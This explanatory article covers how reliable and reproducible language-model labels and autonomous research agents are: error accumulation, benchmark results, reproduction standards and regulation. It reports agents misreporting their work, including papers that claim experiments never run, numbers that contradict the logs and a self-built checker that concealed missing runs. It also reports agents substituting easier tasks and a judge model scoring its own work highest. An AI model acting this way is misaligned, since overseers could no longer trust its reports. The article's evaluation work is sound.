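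Poor predictions can make the corrected interval wider than one from hand labels alone. In the speech example, this would happen if the model were wrong on 30% of speeches, even if it overcounted and undercounted equally. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight $\lambda$ to the model's labels:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\right)$$

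A weight of 0 removes the model's contribution, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. The software sets the weight from the data, so a poor model has little influence.

The main drawback of correcting a model's labels is that real effects become harder to detect than the uncorrected labels would suggest. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections could bring false positives down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 hand labels, compared with 30% to 38% without correction. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 hand labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used a model. This may be partly because some of the datasets were small. One had only 1,599 texts, so 1,000 hand labels would have covered 63% of it and left little for a model to add.

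When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera corrected the congressional tweet estimates with design-based supervised learning, the estimates from all ten set-ups moved to within about 0.02 of the expert result, even for a set-up that had mislabelled 48% of the tweets. The choice of model then mainly affected precision. With hand labels for 10% of the tweets, the confidence interval was 0.30 wide for the best set-up and 0.46 for the worst, compared with 0.25 for the hand labels alone. Combining three open-weight models gave an interval about as narrow as the hand labels alone did, so even the best use of the models in this task added almost nothing to the experts' work.

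## How dependable is an agent that carries out a whole analysis?

An agent that carries out a whole analysis might download data, clean them, choose a statistical model, run it and write up the result. Each step uses the output of earlier ones, so a mistake near the start can spoil everything after it and may not be apparent from the final number. When a model only labels speeches, by contrast, a mistake in one label doesn't affect the next.

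### How small errors build up

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all $n$ steps right is $p^n$. At 99% per step, it gets all of 100 steps right only 37% of the time. To raise that to 90%, it would need to get 99.9% of steps right.

Shorter runs are much safer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time. Companies seem to have learned this from experience. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of agents in everyday use, most of which ran only a handful of steps before a person intervened.

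The formula assumes that every error is permanent, but agents can notice an error message or an odd result and go back. They can also "correct" something that was right. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability $e$, repairs a share $r$ of its errors, and spoils a share $f$ of its correct steps. The chance that a step ends up right is then

$$p = (1-e)(1-f) + er$$

The table shows what this does to a run of 100 steps with an error rate of 1%.

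| Errors the agent repairs | Correct steps it spoils | Chance that all 100 steps end up right |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37% |
| 50% | None | 61% |
| 90% | None | 90% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 55% |

Checking therefore helps a great deal, but a check that damages one correct step in 200 loses most of the benefit.

Errors can also share a cause. Suppose an agent misreads the unit of a data column in 1% of runs, and all 100 steps use that column. Each step is wrong in 1% of runs, as before, but the whole analysis is right in 99% of them because the errors occur in the same runs. But these errors are harder to catch. If the agent writes its own check and assumes the same wrong unit, the analysis will pass.

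### Occasional success and regular success

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how an agent's chance of success changes with the length of a task, meaning how long the task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

The two horizons are far apart. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Error accumulation predicts a gap of roughly this size. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task and never recovers, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

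$$0.5^{\,t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. With $h$ at 60 minutes, the chance is 80% for a task of 19 minutes and 99% for a task of 52 seconds.

Horizons have grown quickly since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, puts the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the same formula held for a 16-hour horizon, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. A laboratory that can't check the result needs a success rate closer to 99%.

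These horizons come mainly from software tasks, where a program can usually test whether the agent succeeded. Scientific analyses often lack such a test, so the horizons may not apply to them.

### Twelve analyses of the same stars

Counting errors also works only if each step has one right answer, but in data analysis several choices can be reasonable. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents try to reproduce 14 published astronomy studies, 13 from *Nature* and one from *The Astrophysical Journal*, using the papers and public data. In 11 of the 13 *Nature* papers, they found at least one ambiguity that forced the agent to make its own choice. One paper, for example, gave three different numbers of simulations (200, 330 and 1,000) for what seemed to be the same test. Some of the reported problems may come from software that misread the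 papers' text, so they aren't proof of errors in the originals.

They studied the *Astrophysical Journal* paper in more depth. In that paper, Rix and colleagues (2022) examined old stars with few heavy elements near the centre of the Milky Way, and found that these stars spread around the centre with a typical distance of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). The agents always confirmed that the stars cluster towards the centre, but they couldn't consistently reproduce the 2.7. The paper left three choices open:

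- which stars to include (three options)
- whether to leave out the part of the sky close to the plane of the galaxy (two options)
- whether to correct a known bias in the distances (two options)

Wang, Qi and colleagues fixed all 12 combinations in advance and ran every one. None of the runs failed, but the answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, or from 20% below the published value of 2.70 to 31% above it. Only one combination gave roughly the published value.

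The correction for bias is small but has a large effect on the calculated distance. A star's parallax is the slight shift in its apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds, so a star 8 kiloparsecs away has a parallax of 0.125. If the telescope reads 0.02 too low, the star appears to be 9.5 kiloparsecs away (1/0.105). The agents had read about the correction of 0.02 in Rix and colleagues' paper, but they didn't recognise that it mattered for the final calculation until they saw the 12 results.

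Half of the 12 analyses leave out a correction that the original paper reports, so it's debatable whether all of them are defensible. The range of their results probably overstates how much careful astronomers would disagree, and is a better guide to what an unsupervised agent might return.

The one match is also weak evidence that an agent followed the original reasoning. If 12 results were spread evenly from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, any published value in that range would lie within about 0.06 kiloparsecs of one of them. An agent that tried several analyses and reported the result closest to the published value would appear to have reproduced the study.

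The experiment covers one quantity from one paper. It is also hard to reproduce, because the methods section still contains placeholders for the model names, versions, temperature and number of runs.

### Nine agents and 15 open problems

A reproduction can be checked against a published answer, but new research has no such answer. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested agents on new research. It recruited ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and stated the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into detailed instructions and grading questions, to which the scientists then made 112 edits.

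Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. Each received the original paper with its code and data, internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the software restarted it up to five times. The agent had to submit a paper along with its code and logs, and all three had to pass a set of yes-or-no questions on three conditions:

- integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper match the logs
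- completeness, meaning that the agent supplied all the required files
- sufficiency, meaning that the work met the scientist's standard for success

None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90 papers the description didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done.

The score is strict because a single failed question fails the whole paper. Each paper had about 18 integrity questions, so errors accumulate here too. For the three agents that had any passes, the table compares the number of papers that would be expected to pass if failures were independent with the number that did.

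| Agent | Integrity questions passed | Papers expected to pass, out of 15 | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 10.1 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 2.5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 1.8 | 6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed slightly fewer questions than Claude Opus 5.5 but had more papers with no failures, so its failures must have been concentrated in fewer papers. Shared causes would produce this pattern. If the failures were independent, it would have had six or more papers with no failures less than 1% of the time.

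None of the 135 papers met every sufficiency requirement, but this strict standard also understates the quality of some of the work. Missing or inadequate files, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, counted against 128 papers, while 83 missed the scientists' numerical or scientific targets. GPT-6 Astra met at least 90% of the sufficiency requirements in 4 of its 15 papers. However, the scientists had described all of these requirements as necessary.

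### Checks that share the fault

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. In 34, it recognised a problem but wrote it up as a limitation or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier.

In one run by Claude Fable 5, the same omission affected both the experiments and the check meant to catch missing ones. The agent planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings each, but the program that launched the experiments included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check that nothing was missing, but built it from the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete, although four of the planned ones had never started.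 The agent continued to trust this result in later reviews. A checker built from the plan would have found the gap.

Taking more time did not clearly improve results. GPT-6 Astra typically finished in 1.3 hours, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took 19.5 hours and did much worse. Longer runs by the same agent were also no better on average than shorter ones. However, an agent probably spends longer on harder problems, which could hide a benefit of extra time.

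### How reliable was the judge?

The judge in this test was also a model, GPT-6 Astra. It graded every submission four times, and a question counted as passed only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed. The submissions included its own, and it gave those the highest scores.

To check the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review papers by three of the other agents without knowing which agent had written them. The team split the reviews into separate points, then counted how many the grading questions covered and how often the judge agreed. The percentages are averages over papers.

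| What the scientists assessed | Points raised | Points the questions covered | Judge's agreement on covered points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The perfect agreement in the first row is less impressive if most of the scientists' verdicts were negative, because a judge that rejected everything would agree with those too. The scientists also weren't asked to compare the papers with the logs, so their reviews don't directly test the integrity verdicts. None of the reviewed papers came from GPT-6 Astra, so the check couldn't show whether the judge favoured its own work.

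Repeated grading was fairly stable. In a sample of 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

Changing the judge made a larger difference. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions for integrity with the same questions. It ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight ones) in the same order, but passed twice as many papers as the first judge. The two judges also ran in different software, so the model may not explain the whole difference. The count of 114 failures therefore depends on the judge. If the second judge had graded all 135 papers and again passed twice as many, 93 would still have failed.

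### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

When a number contradicts the evidence, the agent may have invented it or put a real result in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand to find out which was more common. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The rest were not necessarily invented, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it.

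A laboratory can't reliably check an agent's paper by searching the agent's files for each reported number, because this would accept 87% to 95% of the misplaced numbers. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in its files, and the closest match was a setting for the experiment, not a result.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the files. For example, one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and a results file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The program then repeats the search with ten slightly different values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. If any of these matches equally well, the original match could easily be a coincidence, so the program doesn't certify the number.

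When the program certified a number, people agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But it certified only 23% of all numbers, and most of the rest were also correct. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at a number by hand, not evidence that it's wrong. A language model given the same information recognised more of the correct numbers, but accepted about three times as many misplaced ones.

### Well-defined problems and open ones

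The agents did poorly on open research but do better on problems that have a definite answer. A Russian news report, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert almost a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The physicists initially marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

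Accumulated errors alone can't explain why Astra produced no acceptable paper in 15 attempts. If a follow-up paper consisted of 30 independent problems and Astra had a 98% chance of solving each, it would get all of them right 55% of the time. The physics problems tested known methods, but an open project also requires an agent to decide which experiment would answer the question, keep accurate records and recognise when an approach has failed.

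A smaller study found similar weaknesses. Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista* (2026) reports on the CRUX project, in which agents worked for six days on the questions behind two then unpublished AI papers. Human reviewers applied the standards of a leading conference and gave the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. When feedback was negative, the agents tended to add caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. They also used less than half their budget for calling models. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the scores didn't depend on a model as judge.

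### Testing whether published findings hold up

Replication falls between these extremes, because the agent has a claim to test but must decide how to test it. Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, built a benchmark for this in the social and behavioural sciences. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), it assesses three stages:

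1. The agent finds the information and data it needs.
2. It designs the analysis and carries it out.
3. It compares the result with the original claim.

The agent must register its plan before running the analysis, and part of its score depends on whether it follows the plan. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report the one that matches, which would have been easy in the astronomy case.

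ReplicatorBench also includes studies that didn't replicate, so an agent can't score well by declaring every finding confirmed.

Other benchmarks suggest that replication is difficult for agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading agents score below 20% on tasks that involve replicating a whole paper. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite reproducibility benchmarks on which agents sometimes did worse than random guessing. These scores may already be out of date, since models have improved quickly on other tasks.

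The Center for Open Science is developing a second benchmark on the problem seen in the 12 star analyses. It will test whether agents make consistent and well-justified choices when several analyses of the same data are reasonable.

### Agents that repair scientific software

Agents may be more dependable when they work on an existing program, because they can compare the new output with the old. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report published in July 2026, describes eight such projects, mostly in the life sciences. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, the groups used Claude Code and OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. The work ranged from updating how a program is built to rewriting a whole program to run on graphics processors.

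Some of the results are now in regular use. The maintainers of MHCflurry and cyvcf2, two biology programs, accepted the changes into the official versions. New maintainers took over another project, rustar-aligner, because the original program had been abandoned.

In one project, an agent blamed correct code for a failure caused by a faulty test. This is the kind of false alarm that does so much harm in the table of 100 steps. If nobody had noticed, the agent might have changed the code until it passed the faulty test, and everyone who used the program afterwards would have got wrong results. Someone who knows what the program should calculate can tell whether the code or the test is wrong, which isn't clear from the test result alone.

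The report can't show how often agents succeed at this work. OpenAI calls it retrospective and exploratory, and its accounts of the projects come from the people who did them. OpenAI also sells one of the agents. OpenAI warns that a rewrite without a clear owner can become "tomorrow's abandoned code".

### When the computing environment changes

An agent's results depend on the model and on the software and data around it. Most analyses use packages, which are collections of code that other people wrote and continue to update, and those updates can change the results.

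| Change | What an ordinary script does | What an agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| A package is missing | Stops with an error | Install another package or write its own replacement |
| A package has a new version | Stops, or runs with different defaults | Rewrite the code until it runs |
| A data source has changed | Uses the new data without comment | Use the new data, or look for another source |

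Agents are useful because they can work around problems, but a workaround can also turn a visible failure into a hidden change of method. For example, if a curve-fitting package is missing, the agent may write a replacement that handles outliers differently. The analysis will finish, but its result may be slightly different for a reason recorded only in the logs.

A new version of a software package can change an analysis's results without causing an error. In 2019, for example, scikit-learn, a machine-learning package, changed the default number of decision trees in its random forests from 10 to 100. A script that doesn't specify the number therefore fits a different model after the update, even with the same data and random seed.

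Data sources change too. The stated selection rules in the Milky Way study gave nearly 30,000 stars, but the original analysis used between 18,000 and 20,000. Wang, Qi and colleagues couldn't tell whether an unstated selection rule or a different version of the data caused the difference. The bias correction of 0.02 is also specific to one release of measurements from the Gaia space telescope, so an agent that applied it to a later release could introduce an error.

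Benchmarks often remove these difficulties. Lee and colleagues downloaded the code and data before the agents started, to measure research ability separately from the ability to rebuild old software. Wang, Qi and colleagues fixed the package versions. Both decisions make comparisons between agents fairer, but an agent in an ordinary laboratory may fail in ways that these tests can't detect.

A laboratory can measure the effect with the same two-stage test used for prompts. It runs the agent several times in a stored copy of the environment, then several more times with one package updated or removed.

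## What should be required before relying on a model's result?

After testing a model or an agent, a laboratory still has to decide whether the results are good enough to use. It has to define what counts as a successful repeat, keep records that let someone else attempt one, and require stronger evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm. Laws and official guidance leave most of these decisions to the people who build and use the models.

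### Identical output or the same distribution

The strictest standard of reproduction requires a second group to get exactly the same text or labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a different standard for social science. Because each run is one draw from a distribution of possible results, they count a repeat as successful if it recovers roughly the same distribution, within margins set in advance.

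One proposed margin for accuracy is two standard deviations around the original mean. The same proposal includes similar margins for the spread of the scores, the share of items whose labels change between runs, and the coefficients in the final statistical analysis. The last two matter because a few changed labels on influential items can shift a coefficient even if accuracy stays the same.

On one task, three runs of Gemma 4 had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The mean is 0.5132 and the standard deviation is 0.0011, so a new run would pass if it scored between 0.5111 and 0.5153.

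This margin is imprecise because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If scores follow a normal distribution, a new run of exactly the same procedure would fall outside the margin about 23% of the time. With ten original runs, the figure would be about 9%. The margin also widens as the model gets noisier, so the test is more lenient for an erratic model than for a steady one. A score of 0.50 would fail here, although a difference of 0.013 would rarely matter.

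A safer margin is based on how large a difference would change a conclusion, as in an equivalence test. Suppose a laboratory asks a model for a crystal's band gap 100 times and gets a mean of 3.20 eV with a standard deviation of 0.20 eV. The laboratory decides that the mean may shift by up to 0.10 eV and that the standard deviation must stay between 0.15 and 0.25 eV, and it publishes both limits. Four other laboratories then repeat the work and get the results below, which are invented for this example.

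| Laboratory | Runs | Mean (eV) | Standard deviation (eV) | 95% confidence interval for the shift in the mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 100 | 3.23 | 0.21 | −0.03 to 0.09 | Reproduced |
| Oslo | 10 | 3.23 | 0.21 | −0.12 to 0.18 | Undecided, because there are too few runs |
| Quito | 100 | 3.40 | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 | Not reproduced |
| Seoul | 100 | 3.20 | 0.40 | −0.09 to 0.09 | Not reproduced, because the answers vary too much |

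Seoul's mean matches exactly, but the wider spread suggests that its set-up differs, perhaps in temperature. If the standard were identical output, all four laboratories would almost certainly fail, and Lisbon's result would look no better than Quito's.

Identical output is the right standard for debugging and audits. If a programmer reorganises code without meaning to change what it does, any difference in the output reveals a mistake. An auditor checking whether a published table came from the published code also needs an exact match, since different code could produce a similar table. Both tasks require matching hardware and software, and usually batch-invariant inference.

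For scientific inference, a distribution of results is more useful than one fixed output, which doesn't show how typical it is. This applies even to encoders, which give the same label every time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that RoBERTa could score 0.81 or 0.90 depending on which part of the data they held out for testing. Fixing the split makes the score repeatable, but that split could be a lucky one. They recommend dividing the data into ten parts, testing on each part in turn, and doing this for ten different divisions, which gives 100 scores.

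Social scientists already accept results that nobody can repeat exactly. Two trained people given the same instructions will label some texts differently, and a researcher who pays online workers to label speeches can't recruit the same workers again. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated labelling tasks over several months and found that language models varied more from round to round than online workers did, except for a locally stored Llama model, which varied less than the workers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera consider this lopsided because it compares several models with a single pool of workers.

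### What another person needs to repeat the work

Several groups have published lists of what to report. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires the model's name and version, the date of the study, and any settings the researcher can see. *GUEST* (2026), which covers literature reviews, recommends publishing full logs of prompts and responses if privacy allows, especially for commercial tools. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add hardware, software versions and the number of runs.

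The table combines these lists and shows what a user of a hosted model can't find out.

| What to record | Details | What stays unknown with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Dated snapshot, or a hash of the stored weights | Whether the provider has changed the model behind the name |
| Date | Date and time of each request | What else the provider changed between requests |
| Prompts | Full text, including examples, definitions and the required output format | Instructions that the provider adds |
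| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and seed | Some defaults, and whether every setting took effect |
| Raw outputs | Every response, including refusals and errors | Often the token probabilities |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips, and batch size | Usually all of it |
| Software | Versions of every package, including the program that extracts answers | The provider's serving software |

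For a hosted model, the raw outputs are the most important item on the list, because nobody can regenerate them once the provider withdraws the model.

GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for the behavioural sciences, presents this kind of list as a form. In the version included in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), researchers answer each item briefly, write "N/A" where one doesn't apply, and complete separate entries if they used several models for different purposes.

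A completed form can still leave doubts about the model used. The form in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) lists one model as chatgpt-4o-latest, with a snapshot date of 27 March 2025 and an access period from March to June. Since that name is an alias, some requests may have reached a newer snapshot. The provider also doesn't disclose the model's size, according to the form.

The record should include failed runs. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) separates wrong answers, answers the software couldn't read, and runs that crashed before producing an answer. Only the wrong answers are evidence about the model's scientific reasoning, but all three affect how dependable the whole system is. Suppose 100 runs produce 80 right answers, 8 wrong ones, 7 unreadable ones and 5 crashes. The success rate is 80%, but it rises to 91% (80/88) if the researcher drops the unreadable answers and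 crashes without reporting it.

Rejected prompts are harder to deal with. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think it unrealistic to ask researchers to report every prompt they tried. They ask instead for an account of how the researcher arrived at the final prompt and how changes to the wording affected the output. They admit that this doesn't stop anyone from trying prompts until one gives the desired result. Registering the prompt before labelling the main dataset would be a stronger safeguard.

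### Proposals for autonomous laboratories

Records matter even more when software chooses and runs experiments, because no one may remember what happened. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong, even when the robots work properly, with an autonomous laboratory that reported dozens of new compounds. Later analysis showed that many were ordered versions of materials already known in a disordered form, in which different atoms share the same positions at random. The automated analysis of the crystal structures was also worse than an expert would accept, and one of the compounds had been in the training data.

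Their roadmap, published in July 2026, distinguishes verification, which means checking whether the system carried out the procedure correctly, from validation, which means checking whether the result matches physical reality. In this case, verification would include checking that the software had fitted the X-ray data properly, while validation would mean establishing which material was in the sample. They consider validation the harder problem in the physical sciences because it can be done only by measurement.

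The roadmap makes several proposals for reproducibility and trust:

- Treat the whole run as the thing to reproduce, and record its plan, tool calls, data and model versions, human approvals and test results.
- Record the computing side too, including model settings, retrieved sources, uncertainty estimates and hardware.
- Use physical laws as hard limits that an agent can't override.
- Check any high-consequence action against measurements that the agent doesn't control.
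- Match an agent's freedom to the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and increase it only as evidence of reliability builds up.

The first-year targets include checks throughout an experiment, a benchmark for reproducibility and efficiency, and screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment. A shared system for identifying and governing agents across institutions is due in the second year. The targets have no pass marks, so two laboratories with very different error rates could both claim to meet them.

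In his August 2026 survey of AI scientists, King says benchmarks for these systems should include calibration drift, missing data, instrument failure, contaminated samples and contradictory literature. The system should detect the problem, identify its likely cause and recover without unsafe improvisation. Four such tests for a system that measures band gaps could look like this.

| Condition | How to create it | Sound response |
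|---|---|---|
| Calibration drift | Add another 0.01 eV to the readings after every batch | Notice that a reference sample has shifted, and stop |
| Missing data | Delete the thickness of every tenth sample | Report the gap instead of filling it in silently |
| Instrument failure | Return the same spectrum for every sample | Reject the readings and ask for an inspection |
| Independent site | Repeat the work with another group's instrument | Reach the same conclusion within the stated tolerance |

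The last test matters because, as King points out, several laboratories can get the same false result if their software has the same fault. His standard for reproducibility therefore requires different instruments, operators, materials and methods of analysis.

In an earlier experiment, Eve, a robot scientist that King helped to develop, tested claims from the cancer literature with two teams and different breast cancer cell lines. The experiment found significant evidence that 43 statements were repeatable, but evidence of reproducibility or robustness for only 22.

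King also wants records to include what a machine did as well as what it was told to do. If a robot is told to dispense 100 microlitres but a blockage reduces the volume to 80, a log of commands alone would be misleading.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a procedure for catching calibration drift. The laboratory decides in advance what reading will trigger an alarm, then measures stable reference samples among the real ones. Suppose the reference should read 3.20 eV, with a standard deviation of 0.01 eV, and the alarm is set at three standard deviations. If the reference reads 3.21 eV after 40 samples and 3.24 eV after 60, the laboratory stops, sets aside samples 41 to 60, recalibrates the instrument and measures the reference again. It then reports which samples it excluded and whether excluding them changes the conclusion. The model's confidence can't replace the reference,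 because it may stay high while the instrument drifts.

A similar method can test a model that checks other people's work. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends giving the model some material known to be correct and some with known errors. In a demonstration with organic chemistry, the model missed two errors at first but found them when asked to check again by someone claiming authority. It also detected a mistake in units but got the corrected calculation wrong, and it raised speculative concerns about the correct material. Each test ran only once, so the results don't show how often these things happen. Still, they are a reason for a laboratory to count false alarms and check the model's corrections separately.

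### What official rules require

Official rules give little detail on how stable a model's answer must be. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that this duty applies only to high-risk systems, which can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These include some systems used in education, law enforcement and public services.

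The AI Act doesn't give a number for "appropriate" accuracy or robustness. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose and the current state of the art. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the definition of robustness is still not specific enough, and that it's unclear how much detail the planned technical standards will add. Developers therefore have to propose their own limits. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance question about what numerical threshold corresponds to appropriate robustness, but leaves the answer to the developer.

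The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Many research models will never have to meet the requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Article 2(6), as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A model built only to predict band gaps for research would qualify. A general chatbot wouldn't, because according to the explanatory text published by the Future of Life Institute, other systems remain subject to the Act even when researchers use them. Article 15 still wouldn't apply to most laboratory uses of the chatbot, because being subject to the Act doesn't make it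 high-risk.

Researchers who publish their models have less certainty. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the AI Act doesn't properly account for the common practice of using sites such as GitHub to release a model alongside a paper.

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes recommendations to companies on models that support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. In June 2026, the FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft.

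The FDA proposes a seven-step process for assessing whether a model's output is credible for a specific use, with the amount of evidence depending on the risk, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The risk depends on how much the output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model that sorts side-effect reports for a doctor to read would therefore need less evidence than the same model deciding alone which patients need monitoring. Sterne Kessler, another law firm, lists changes in performance over time among the problems the process is meant to address.

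ISO/IEC 24029 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The NIST framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept.

Journals can require authors to disclose how they used a model, but this doesn't guarantee good reporting. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera say that the standards at leading political science journals have not closed the reporting gap, particularly for work with language models. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite evidence that disclosure policies have done little to reduce undisclosed AI-assisted writing.

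| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | Does it set a number for robustness? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Those responsible for high-risk systems, once the postponed duties apply | No |
| FDA draft guidance | Nobody, since it only makes recommendations | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | No general pass mark |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | No |
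| Journal disclosure policies | Authors who submit to the journal | Generally not, since they concern reporting |

### Requirements that fit the use

Since no official rule sets a limit, a laboratory has to choose its own. One way is to compare the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent. If an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, a check catches a share $d$ of wrong answers, and acting on a wrong answer would cost $L$, the check is worth paying for if it costs less than

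$$p \times d \times L$$

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong and a check catches 80% of them. If a wrong answer wastes an experiment that costs €200, the check is worth up to €8 per answer. If it could cause €1 million of damage, the same check is worth up to €40,000.

The requirements below apply this reasoning to three uses. They combine the proposals and test results described so far, and no official body has adopted them.

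| | Suggesting ideas | Labelling data | Supporting a safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Which solvents might dissolve this compound? | Does this speech blame the government for poverty? | Can this mixture be heated safely to 80°C? |
| Records | Model, date and prompt | Every item in the table of records | The same, plus each action taken and who approved it |
| Repeated runs | Optional | Several full runs, with the spread reported | Several, with a tolerance set in advance |
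| Changes in wording, notation or model | Optional, though they may produce more ideas | Several prompts and at least two models, with the final estimate reported for each | Every form of input that staff might use, with any unsafe change in the answer counted as a failure |
| Check against the truth | The experiment that tests the idea | A random hand-checked sample, used to correct the estimate | Known cases from the same equipment and conditions, and an independent measurement before anyone acts |
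| Change of model | No retest needed | Finish the dataset with one version, or check a new sample | Retest before further use |
| If the check fails | Discard the idea | Label more by hand, or report that the result depends on the model | Don't use the model for this decision |

The requirements should depend more on how the result will be used than on what the model was asked. A suggested solvent is only an idea while a chemist looks up its hazards and tests a small amount, but it becomes a safety decision if an agent orders 20 litres and starts heating it.

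Safety decisions also need many more test cases. Ruling out a 5% rate of differing answers took 59 identical answers in a row, as calculated earlier. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes dangerous mistakes in fewer than 1% of cases, a laboratory needs 299 independent cases with no dangerous mistakes. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Asking about the same mixture 299 times doesn't count, because a systematic error would probably recur every time.

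Few laboratories have thousands of suitable cases, so most of the protection has to come from an independent measurement. For the mixture in the table, a chemist could heat a small sample in a calorimeter, which measures the heat a reaction releases. The model's answer could help plan that test but shouldn't replace it.

### Do strict rules hold back research?

Critics could reasonably object that these requirements make research slower and more expensive. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, and hand-checking hundreds of speeches takes days. King warns that requiring a person to approve every action a machine takes may slow science without making it more reliable.

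A meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI found that, on average, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were particularly common in decision-making tasks. Requiring a person to approve every answer could therefore add delay and even reduce accuracy.

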